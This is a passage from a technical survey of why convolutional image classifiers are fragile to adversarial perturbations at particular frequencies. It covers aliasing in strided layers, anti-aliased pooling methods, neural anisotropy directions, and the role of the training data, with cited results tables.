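| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
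| 1 | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

The wave with three cycles matches the wave with one because the conjugate partner of frequency 3 is frequency 5, which is 1 + 4. Frequency 2 folds onto its own partner, frequency 6, so the result depends on phase. A wave with two cycles becomes 1, −1, 1, −1 if it starts at a crest, but all zeros if it is shifted by one sample.

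In general, suppose a filter multiplies each frequency k of an N-sample row by H[k], and the layer then keeps every s-th sample. Under the unitary transform, the output coefficients are

Y[k] = (1/√s) Σ H[k + lN/s] · X[k + lN/s]

where l runs from 0 to s − 1. In an image, each output frequency collects s² input frequencies and the constant is 1/s. Aliasing disappears if the filter removes every wave with N/(2s) or more cycles. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the same formula and condition, with a different scaling, to networks that classify X-rays.

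### What a strided layer is most sensitive to

For layers with stride 1, the most sensitive input directions can all be single waves. Tsuzuku and Sato also proved that for a convolutional layer with stride s, each of these directions can be a combination of up to s² waves that fold together. The proof assumes wrap-around padding and an image width divisible by s. The result also covers average pooling, which is a strided convolution with equal weights.

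In the eight-sample row, dropping every second sample shortens a constant perturbation from length 1 to 0.71, and it shortens the fastest wave by the same amount. An equal mixture of the two, also of length 1, is ½, 0, ½, 0, and so on. It keeps its full length because it is zero at the samples the layer discards. In an image, a stride of 2 merges four waves, and the best mixture disturbs the output twice as much as any one of them. The single Fourier attack can't use such mixtures, so it may underestimate how fragile a strided network is.

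Folding also affects the sparsity that the linear theory predicts. If a linear network first discards every second sample, its end-to-end weights are zero at those positions. This forces β̂[k] and β̂[k + 4] to be equal, so the network can't use one frequency without its alias.

Suppose the training signal is constant, with a coefficient of 2 at the mean. A classifier using all eight samples can put a weight of ½ on the mean alone, which gives a margin of 1 and withstands a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack of size 2. The strided classifier must also put a weight of ½ on the fastest wave. This adds nothing to the margin but doubles the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the weights, which halves the robust ε to 1. In an image, the robust ε would fall to a quarter of its original value. Filtering with weights of ¼, ½, ¼ before discarding samples removes the fastest wave and restores the robust ε to its original value. Robustness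 to a Fourier-ℓ1 attack is 2 in every case, because the classifier's largest Fourier weight never changes.

### Fine waves disguised as coarse ones

If a wave that alternately raises and lowers pixels by 10 brightness levels reaches a stride-2 layer unfiltered, it comes out as a uniform change of 10 levels. Later layers cannot distinguish a brighter picture from one with fine stripes using that output alone. Downsampling can also change the direction of stripes. On a 32-by-32 image, fine, nearly horizontal stripes with 15 cycles down and 2 across become a broad diagonal pattern with 1 cycle down and 2 across.

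*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) describes an aliasing attack built by hand. The target calculated horizontal brightness differences and kept only the pixels in even rows and columns. Adding a high-frequency pattern of at most 16/255 barely altered the visible image but greatly changed the output, because the pattern overlapped there with the image's own low frequencies. The attacker could use the discarded pixels to hide the change.

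In principle, a trained network has more protection than this toy system. Its learned filters act before the stride discards anything, so they could remove the high frequencies first. Several channels can also preserve what one channel loses. For example, if one filter copies each pixel and another copies its right-hand neighbor, the two strided outputs together contain the whole row. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that redundancy between channels helped networks tell oscillations apart. But they found that a trained image classifier didn't prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could have learned the necessary filters.

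### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before downsampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to do this while keeping max pooling. Ordinary max pooling takes the maximum at every position and then discards some of the positions, and Zhang's BlurPool adds a blur between these two steps.

On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one sample, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Adding a ¼, ½, ¼ blur between the max and the subsampling gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, which are much closer together.

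Zhang tested three blur filters of increasing strength. On a row of eight samples, they multiply each frequency by these factors:

| Filter weights, before scaling | 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |

The stronger filters suppress the three-cycle wave better, but they also weaken the one-cycle wave it would alias to. None of them removes aliasing completely.

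On ImageNet, the three filters made a ResNet-50 more likely to give two shifted copies of an image the same label, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and Zhang reports better robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. However, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found in its own tests that anti-aliasing had a relatively small effect on sensitivity to shifts. For images unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still changed the top label up to 20% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues also studied where to place blurs, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba say that work was concerned with accuracy on ordinary images.

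A network that resists random noise can still be vulnerable to attacks. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that a suitable low-pass filter k pixels wide reduces the energy of random noise at least in proportion to 1/k². Random noise spreads over all frequencies, and the filter removes most of them. But an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the low frequencies that the filter lets through.

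### Cutting off the high frequencies

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) remove aliasing completely in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*. Their FLC pooling takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, and transforms the result back at half the width and height. The sharp cutoff removes the high frequencies that would otherwise fold into the lower ones.

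FLC pooling helped little by itself. The table compares a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, both after ordinary training. PGD is the usual multi-step gradient attack. The figures are accuracies in percent, except in the last row, which shows how often the predicted label stayed the same after a shift.

| Test | Ordinary downsampling | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 95.08 | 94.66 |
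| Common corruptions | 74.38 | 74.70 |
| PGD, pixel limit 1/255 | 7.15 | 10.00 |
| PGD, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 6.68 | 11.27 |
| Consistency under shifts | 86.48 | 94.46 |

FLC pooling made the network much more stable under shifts, but a perturbation of one brightness level still made it misclassify most images. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing isn't enough without adversarial training.

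They then trained networks on perturbations from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. This form of adversarial training takes little compute, but it often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists one-step attacks but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. The next table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. Early stopping means ending training before robustness collapses.

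| Downsampling | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.09 | 11.13 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 3.76 | 28.54 | 10.88 |
| BlurPool | 0.06 | 0.00 | 12.43 |
| FLC pooling | 36.69 | 38.37 | 15.40 |

The large differences on CIFAR-10 mostly reflect which training runs collapsed. FLC pooling prevented the collapse, but BlurPool didn't. On CIFAR-100, where no network collapsed, FLC pooling raised accuracy over ordinary downsampling by only 4.3 points on perturbed images and 2.7 points on unperturbed ones. Preventing the collapse is useful in practice because FGSM training with FLC pooling took only 1.26 times as long per epoch, compared with 4.23 times for PGD training. But this benefit to training doesn't show that aliasing makes a finished network fragile.

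A sharp cutoff produces ringing, faint ripples beside every edge. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduce the ripples by fading out the higher frequencies before the cut. They tested this version, called ASAP, on ImageNet networks without adversarial training. The figures are for a ResNet-50, in percent, with a pixel limit of 1/255 for both attacks. APGD is the multi-step attack in AutoAttack that sets its step sizes automatically.

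| Downsampling | Unperturbed | Corruptions | FGSM | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.85 | 40.80 | 36.00 | 0.07 |
| FLC pooling | 77.13 | 50.51 | 59.05 | 0.53 |
| ASAP | 77.12 | 50.76 | 57.72 | 0.67 |

The gain of more than 20 points against the one-step attack almost disappears against the stronger one. The ten-point gain on corrupted images may not come entirely from pooling, since the ordinary network used pretrained weights while the other two were newly trained. On four CIFAR-10 networks, ASAP changed accuracy under APGD by between −0.8 and +2.7 points.

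With FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the ASAP results again depend on collapsed runs. Over three runs, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 21.1% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Two runs near 32% and one at zero would give roughly these figures. ASAP averaged 32.7% with little variation, so it may simply have avoided a collapse. On a PreAct-ResNet-18, where ordinary training was stable, ASAP improved accuracy only from 32.5% to 33.2%.

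### Whether aliasing causes fragility

Earlier measurements by the same group had suggested a closer link between aliasing and robustness. Adversarially trained networks showed less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary networks, and aliasing rose when FGSM training collapsed. But the reduced aliasing could be an effect of adversarial training rather than a cause of robustness, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies, and filters that pass less high-frequency content also produce less aliasing.

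Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba came closer to a causal test by changing the layers and retraining the network. They blurred before strides and around max pooling. Because ReLU creates new high frequencies, they applied it on a finer grid and blurred the result. They also adjusted it to leave at least 60% of the values in each channel unclipped. For comparison, they trained a network that only blurred the input image, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The table gives the percentage accuracy of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The pixel limits are apparently in brightness levels.

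| Network | No attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.48 | 30.58 | 3.36 | 0.03 |
| Blurred input | 81.61 | 39.86 | 10.54 | 0.35 |
| Anti-aliased layers | 83.13 | 54.75 | 22.27 | 1.84 |
| Adversarial training | 75.35 | 64.67 | 52.90 | 29.90 |

At a perturbation limit of 2, blurring the input gave less than half the gain of the anti-aliased layers, which suggests that their benefit doesn't come only from removing high frequencies from the image. This is the best evidence that aliasing contributes to fragility, but the contribution seems limited to small perturbations. At a limit of 8, the anti-aliased network was almost as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

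The two networks also differ in more than aliasing. The anti-aliased network blurs repeatedly, so it may remove more high-frequency content than a single blur at the input, and only it includes the ReLU adjustment. On VGG-11, blurring the layers without that adjustment worked about as well as the full set of changes, but on a ResNet-50 it did clearly worse.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested their networks only with gradient attacks, so the true accuracies under attack may be lower than the ones they report. They argue that their networks can't mask gradients because every layer is differentiable and the networks train normally, but differentiable networks can mask gradients too.

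Anti-aliasing the first two or three of five blocks usually gave most of the benefit. This fits the idea that attacks exploit early layers, whose feature maps still resemble images. However, *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) found more high-frequency energy in deeper feature maps and used stronger blurs there, so deeper layers don't necessarily alias less.

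Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training had mixed effects. At a limit of 8, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.1% to 39.5% under the pixel-limited attack but rose from 22.3% to 38.3% under the ℓ2 attack. The networks had trained only against pixel-limited perturbations, so anti-aliasing may help robustness carry over to other norms. An evaluation with the full AutoAttack suite would make the evidence for this more convincing.

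An experiment on deblurring suggests that removing high frequencies is not what makes a network more robust. *Beware of Aliases* (2024) compares FLC pooling, which removes them, with a downsampling method that preserves them. After ten steps of PGD, the images restored with FLC pooling had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.00 decibels, while those restored with the other method had 18.91, which corresponds to about half the squared error. However, the second network also used a new upsampling method, and restoring an image requires fine detail that a classifier may not need.

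The frequencies of the attacks are also inconclusive. In Grabinski and colleagues' experiments, perturbations against the ordinary FGSM-trained network had high-frequency structure, while those against the FLC network changed the image more globally. But only the ordinary network had collapsed during training. Successful adversarial training is known to shift a network's vulnerability toward low frequencies, so the pooling may have affected the attacks' frequencies only indirectly.

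These studies mainly measure overall accuracy under attack, but the folding formula can also be tested on particular pairs of waves. On a 32-pixel row, waves with 1 and 15 cycles become identical at stride 2. If the 15-cycle wave causes errors through aliasing, adding a 1-cycle wave of the opposite sign should cancel much of the harm, once the attacker adjusts the strengths for the filters before the stride. If the network instead responds to the fine stripes themselves, adding the second wave should not reduce the harm. Replacing that stride with FLC pooling should remove the cancellation and leave the network's response to the 1-cycle wave largely unchanged.

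## Direction preferences an architecture has before training

Pooling affects which patterns a network can learn as well as how the trained network responds to waves. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* by making a simple two-class dataset for each Fourier wave, in which only that wave revealed the class. Large convolutional networks could learn some of these datasets but not others.

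### One dataset per wave

Every image in a dataset has the form

x = ε · y · v + w

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a real wave of length 1, and ε is the strength of the class signal, not an attacker's budget. The term w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and none along v. The sign of ⟨v, x⟩ therefore always gives the correct label.

The training and test sets each had 10,000 grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, the noise in a typical image has a length of about 96, compared with 1 for the signal. A network that doesn't learn the signal can still fit the training images by memorizing their noise.

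Logistic regression, which learns one weight per pixel, classified new images almost perfectly whichever wave carried the signal. VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet fitted nearly all the training images in every dataset, but did well on new images for only some waves. LeNet, a much smaller network, also learned only some of the waves. Each architecture had its own pattern of successes and failures, and shifting the waves by a quarter of a cycle didn't change the overall pattern.

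The failures depended on the amount of noise. Without noise, the larger networks learned every wave, while LeNet still failed on a few. Even with little noise (σ = 0.5), training took many more steps for some waves than for others. In a later test with other directions, ResNet-18 learned the signal in every one, given enough training images. So the architecture makes some directions need more data or longer training, but it doesn't make them impossible to learn.

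When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all pooling layers, the differences between waves mostly disappeared and test accuracy improved. Removing pooling gives a network more capacity, so excess capacity can't explain the failures. They describe two ways pooling could cause the failures.

### Signal lost in pooling

An average-pooling layer multiplies each frequency k by a factor m̂[k], then keeps every S-th sample, which folds S frequencies into one. The class signal ends up at the same output frequency as the noise from the other waves. A theorem by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only the pooled output. For a signal at frequency ℓ in a row of N samples, this accuracy rises with γ(ℓ), where

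γ²(ℓ) = |m̂[ℓ]|² / Σ |m̂[ℓ + kN/S]|²

and k runs from 1 to S − 1. The numerator measures how much of the signal gets through, and the denominator how much noise lands on top of it. The published formula also multiplies γ² by S. This factor should cancel, because discarding samples shrinks signal and noise equally, but it doesn't affect the ranking of frequencies.

For real-valued signals, the best accuracy is Φ(γε/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table applies this formula to a row of eight samples, with ε = 1 and σ = 3. The layer averages neighboring pairs and keeps every second result.

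| Cycles in the signal wave | Factor for the signal | Factor for the noise folded onto it | γ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 2.41 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 55% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Before pooling, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy in every row. After pooling, a three-cycle signal is nearly useless because averaging weakens it but barely weakens the one-cycle noise that has the same output frequency.

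The theorem assumes that pooling acts directly on the image. In real networks, trained filters could remove the noise before pooling, so lost signal can't fully explain why these networks fail.

### Uneven curvature of the loss

Even if a good solution exists, gradient descent may approach it slowly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that works directly on Fourier coefficients:

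f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vector φ stands for a stack of convolutional layers and has one trainable factor per frequency. The vector m contains the fixed factors of the pooling filter, A folds the frequencies together, and θ contains the weights of the last layer. If m[ℓ] isn't zero, the model can isolate the signal by setting φ[ℓ] to 1/m[ℓ] and every other entry of φ to zero. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for every wave with a nonzero m[ℓ].

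The speed of training still depends on the wave. The relevant quantity is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as a weight changes. For squared error and random weights, a lemma gives the average curvature with respect to φ[k]. The noise contributes 2σ²σ_θ²m[k]² at every frequency, where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the weights in θ. The signal adds 2ε²σ_θ²m[ℓ]², but only at its own frequency. The largest noise curvature limits the learning rate, since bigger steps would overshoot in that direction. Progress on the signal therefore depends on the ratio

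ζ(ℓ) = ε²m[ℓ]² / (σ² · max m²)

Training finds the signal quickly if ζ is far above 1 and slowly if it is near or below 1. In the eight-sample example with σ = 0.5, ζ is 3.4 for a one-cycle signal and 0.59 for a three-cycle signal. With σ = 3, the values fall to 0.09 and 0.02. A deep network may memorize the noise long before it finds such a weak signal.

The lemma describes a linear model with random weights, so it mainly concerns the start of training. But it fits the finding that some waves took longer to learn even with little noise.

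### Finding the directions without training

Datasets built on waves can only show preferences among waves. Networks scored about the same on most random directions, probably because each contains a little of every wave, so testing those was no more informative. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore looked for a way to compute the preferences from the architecture itself. They define its neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular unit vectors, ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them.

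Their derivation starts with just two images, x with label +1 and x + v with label −1. To tell them apart, the network's output must change along v. For a short v, this change is about vᵀ∇f(x), the component of the input gradient along v. One can then ask how many randomly initialized networks already have a large component in that direction. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, gives an upper bound:

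P((vᵀ∇f)² ≥ η) ≤ vᵀCv / η, with C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

The average in C is over random initial weights. If vᵀCv is small, few random networks have a steep output along v, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a large value means many do. The argument is therefore better for ruling out directions than for ranking the rest. A separate argument about training speed leads to another matrix, whose leading directions were similar to C's in practice but harder to compute.

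The NADs are the eigenvectors of C, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. To find them, one

1. draws random weights from the architecture's usual initialization;
2. estimates the gradient at a fixed input by raising and lowering each pixel in turn;
3. repeats this for many draws and runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most.

In the linear pooling model, the eigenvectors of C are single waves, and their eigenvalues are proportional to m[k]². The pooling filter alone determines their order. For a filter that averages two neighbors, the order runs from the mean to the fastest wave. Logistic regression and a ReLU network with one fully connected hidden layer have no preferred directions, because their C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

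Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with NADs in place of waves. Test accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last, although it hadn't fallen steadily with frequency. This is strong evidence for the method, because the ranking came entirely from untrained networks. A fully connected network with three hidden layers learned the signal in every direction. Of the networks tested, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the strongest preferences, although they also do best on photographs.

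### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test whether NADs matter for real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial clue to the CIFAR-10 training set. They replaced each image's component along a chosen NAD with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the image's class. Two signs and three color channels allow only six codes, so they used two neighboring NADs to encode the ten classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a component of 0.05 is about 0.4 brightness levels per pixel. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs and tested it on unmodified images.

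Test accuracy was very low when the clue was in the first NADs, which suggests that the network relied on the clue and learned little else. Accuracy rose as the clue moved to later NADs and was close to normal for the last ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that a network learns to use features in roughly the order of the NADs, and stops adding new ones once it can fit the training data.

Natural image content may also have contributed to this pattern, because unmodified test images have their own components along the chosen NADs. If these components are large in the early NADs, they could greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that relies even slightly on the clue. The same reliance would do less harm in directions where photographs have little content.

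A second test reversed the order of each image's NAD components, moving the content of the first direction to the last and vice versa. This transformation is reversible and preserves all distances between images. Several convolutional networks still reached almost zero training error, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original images, so these architectures suit ordinary photographs better than the reversed ones. But the reversal also scrambles the local edges and textures that small filters detect. A random rotation of pixel space might lower test accuracy as much, and the experiment would need that control to attribute the loss to the order of the NADs.

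A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the work, also found NADs interesting but considered their effect on real tasks unclear.

### What happens during training

NADs describe networks with random weights, but an attacker targets a trained network. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) studies what happens during training.

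The main example is a task that no linear classifier can solve. The data from the two classes lie on two concentric circles in a plane, with random noise in all the other directions. A wide enough fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn the circular boundary in any plane. ResNet18 rarely generalized when the plane was random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane were directions the architecture favors, but failed when only one was.

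Movahedi and colleagues call the matrix C, averaged over many inputs, the average geometry G. They compute it at any point in training, and at initialization its eigenvectors are the NADs. They then calculate how G starts to change under gradient flow. Let Σ be the sum of xxᵀ over the training images, which records how much the data vary in each direction. For a wide fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, the change in G is approximately proportional to Σ. For a wide linear convolutional network with global average pooling, it is approximately proportional to

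G Σ G

so variation in the data affects the gradient only through the architecture's own preferences. If the data vary equally in all directions, a direction with one tenth of another's eigenvalue changes only one hundredth as much.

They also give an example small enough to check by hand. A filter with weights a and b slides along three pixels without wrapping round, and the network averages the two outputs:

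f(x) = ½[a·x₁ + (a + b)·x₂ + b·x₃]

Before scaling to unit length, the NADs are (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0. Adding the pattern (1, −1, 1) changes the output by ½[a − (a + b) + b], which is zero for any a and b, so training can never make this network respond to that pattern.

In larger networks, low eigenvalues are usually small rather than zero. Under the geometric invariance hypothesis of Movahedi and colleagues, the gradient covariance changes very little throughout training along directions with small eigenvalues. The theorems cover only the very start of training, and the change they describe doesn't depend on the labels. In linear regression, this initial change shrinks the gradient along the directions in which the data vary most. The theorems therefore show where the gradient can change easily, but not that it grows there.

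Experiments by Movahedi and colleagues provide more direct support. They trained networks on random labels, using data that varied mostly along either the favored or the unfavored directions. The gradient covariance changed much less when the data varied mostly along the unfavored directions. They also relabeled CIFAR-10 images according to their component along a single direction, using linear, quadratic and sinusoidal rules. All the networks fitted the training images perfectly, but test accuracy was lower for directions with smaller eigenvalues, and it dropped more steeply for the more complicated rules.

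Movahedi and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their alignment with the favored directions and removed the lowest-scoring half. ResNet18 reached 73.2% test accuracy when trained on the remaining images, compared with 71.8% when half the images were removed at random. LeNet reached 58.5%, compared with 56.6% after random removal. The initial geometry contains only a little information about which images are useful.

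These experiments used small networks and small images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that tracked or ranked directions, Movahedi and colleagues also left out batch normalization because it makes the initial geometry depend on the training data. The results may therefore not fully carry over to standard ResNets.

Movahedi and colleagues prove that G is a multiple of the identity for convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections. This agrees with the earlier finding that removing pooling evened out the differences between waves. The theorem also means small filters don't create a preference for any frequency at initialization, apart from effects near the image border. If small-kernel networks rely more on high frequencies than full-width ones, as Ortega Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the difference must arise during training.

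### Easy to learn and easy to attack

A direction is easy to learn if a network can be trained to find a class signal along it from few examples, and easy to attack if a small change along it alters a trained network's predicted class. A direction can have one property without the other, because ease of learning depends on the architecture and its initial weights, while ease of attack depends on what the network has learned.

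Logistic regression has no preferred directions before training. But if it learns to classify one of the single-wave datasets by v alone, an attacker can change any predicted label with a perturbation along v only slightly longer than 1, about 1% of the length of the noise. A ResNet-18 that fails to learn the same signal may barely respond to v. It has memorized the training noise instead, so it is probably vulnerable in other directions.

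Results on photographs give another reason to distinguish ease of learning from fragility. According to *neural anisotropy directions*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, LTS4, the NADs of most convolutional networks lie mainly at low frequencies. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes them the same way. If ease of learning determined fragility, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks should be most fragile at low frequencies. In the heat maps by Yin and colleagues, an ordinary WideResNet was instead fragile at all but the lowest frequencies, probably because networks have to amplify the faint high frequencies in photographs to use them.

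The input gradient is the main link between a network's training and its vulnerability to attack. Under the invariance hypothesis, this gradient changes little along the last NADs during training. If it is also small there before training, attacks along those directions should stay weak afterward. The hypothesis doesn't predict which early NADs will become fragile, since that depends on where the training data contain useful signals.

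The poisoning experiment adds some indirect evidence by showing that a network can come to depend on a very faint pattern in its early NADs, which someone with access to the training data could exploit. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that NADs might help attackers, but they didn't try to fool a normally trained network by adding NADs to its test images. Ordinary gradients also gave no meaningful results, so they estimated gradients by changing pixels by 100 units. NADs computed this way describe the network's behavior over distances far larger than an adversarial perturbation, which makes their link to small perturbations less certain.

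A direct test would be to add each NAD of a ResNet-18 to ordinary test images at the same ℓ2 length and measure the fool ratio. Repeating this with a network trained on the reversed CIFAR-10 images would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The architecture would be the more likely cause if the same NADs remained the most damaging, and the data would be more likely if the fragile directions moved with the image content.

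### Directions that are not single waves

Some architectures have NADs that combine many waves. The first NADs of ResNet-18 look like combs in the Fourier domain, with separate spikes at several frequencies. Those of DenseNet-121 don't run in order from low to high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not identify which layers produce these patterns. Striding is a plausible cause of the combs, because it can force equal weights on frequencies that alias to one another. Border effects can also mix waves. In the three-pixel network, the top NAD, (1, 2, 1), has 89% of its power at the mean and 11% in the one-cycle wave.

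Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) make a similar point about networks that generate images in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*. They tested five standard sets of patterns, including cosine waves and single pixels, and argue that such sets can't be expected to reveal a network's preferences in general, because they have no connection to its architecture. Eigenvalues relate to learning differently in these networks, where data along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues were the easiest to model.

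How much effect an attacker loses by using a single wave depends on how the perturbation is limited. If a linear classifier's weight vector is a comb of four equally strong real waves, combining all four doubles the effect under an ℓ2 limit, as it does for four waves that fold together. Under a limit on the largest pixel change, this advantage may disappear. If the four waves peak at the same pixel, each can have only a quarter of the amplitude, and together they have the same effect as one wave at full strength. The single Fourier attack uses a pixel limit, so it isn't necessarily a poor choice against a classifier with a comb-shaped weakness.

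Heat maps are more likely to miss such a weakness because they test one wave at a time. The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack takes the phases of all frequencies from the gradient, so it can exploit a comb without knowing its shape in advance. An attacker restricted to one direction could try the leading NADs as well as the single waves.

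## How the training data decides which frequencies are fragile

A frequency is useful to a network in training only if it helps the network tell the training images apart. Another possible explanation for frequency-specific fragility is therefore that attacks succeed at the frequencies that carry class information in the dataset, regardless of architecture. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, and much of it comes from retraining the same networks on images with altered frequencies.

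### Distance to the boundary in each band

The group that introduced NADs also ran the most direct tests of this explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far an image has to move within one frequency band before its predicted label changes. They took small blocks of cosine coefficients, running from the lowest frequencies to the highest. In each block they ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. The ℓ2 length of that perturbation is the band margin, and a small one means that the network is fragile in that band. For a linear classifier,

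band margin = |⟨β, x⟩| / (length of the part of β that lies in the band)

The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction revealed the class and the other 99 held random noise. A deep fully connected network had a median margin of 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. The median was 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace that could overlap with the useful direction. The method can therefore miss a fragile direction if the chosen basis mixes it with useless ones. On real images, margins differed clearly between bands of cosine waves, but not in a random basis.

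On MNIST and ImageNet, the band margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were much more even across frequencies. Within each dataset, the pattern was similar for every architecture tested, from LeNet to DenseNet-121. But these were all convolutional networks with small filters, so this similarity doesn't rule out an effect of architecture.

### Flipping the frequencies

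To test whether the pattern came from the images or the networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's cosine coefficients along both axes, which swaps low and high frequencies. They then trained the same architectures on the frequency-flipped images. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the same kind of images as in training.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Flipped images |
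|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35 | 99.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39 | 87.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 91.19 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 68.12 |

On MNIST and ImageNet the band margins flipped too, so the networks became fragile at high frequencies and robust at low ones. On CIFAR-10 the margins had differed little between bands, so they changed little.

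The cosine flip is a cleaner test than reversing the NADs because it lowers accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 far less. Accuracy drops only slightly because the flip keeps most of the image's local structure. In a long row, about 80% or more of each pixel's power stays on that pixel or its immediate neighbors, with alternating signs, so small filters can still find local patterns.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the training data cause the differences in margin. The experiment supports this, since only the images changed. However, the new margins weren't an exact mirror image of the old ones, so the architecture may also have some effect. The flip also changes both the class information and the strength at each frequency, so it can't show which of them matters.

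### Removing frequencies

Filtering gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. A DenseNet-121 trained on images with only the lowest 16 frequencies per axis had large margins at high frequencies. It still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, about three percentage points less than a network trained on the original training images. A network first trained on the original images also lost its high-frequency fragility after a few more epochs on filtered ones.

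In the opposite test, networks trained on the original images classified the filtered ones. VGG-19 got 61.4% right, ResNet-18 47.0% and DenseNet-121 27.5%. All three had learned from the same images, with the same high frequencies available, but they must have come to depend on those frequencies to different degrees. The training data alone therefore didn't determine how much each network used them.

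### How useful high frequencies are

*Hold me tight!* assumes that high frequencies help networks classify CIFAR-10 images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) had already found examples of this in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each image into a low-frequency part, made of waves with up to 12 cycles, and a high-frequency part, made of waves with more. For some images, a ResNet-18 gave the right label from the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, and the wrong label from the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original.

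They then trained networks on only one part and tested them on the original images. The radius in the table is the cutoff between low and high frequencies, measured in cycles, and the figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Radius | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

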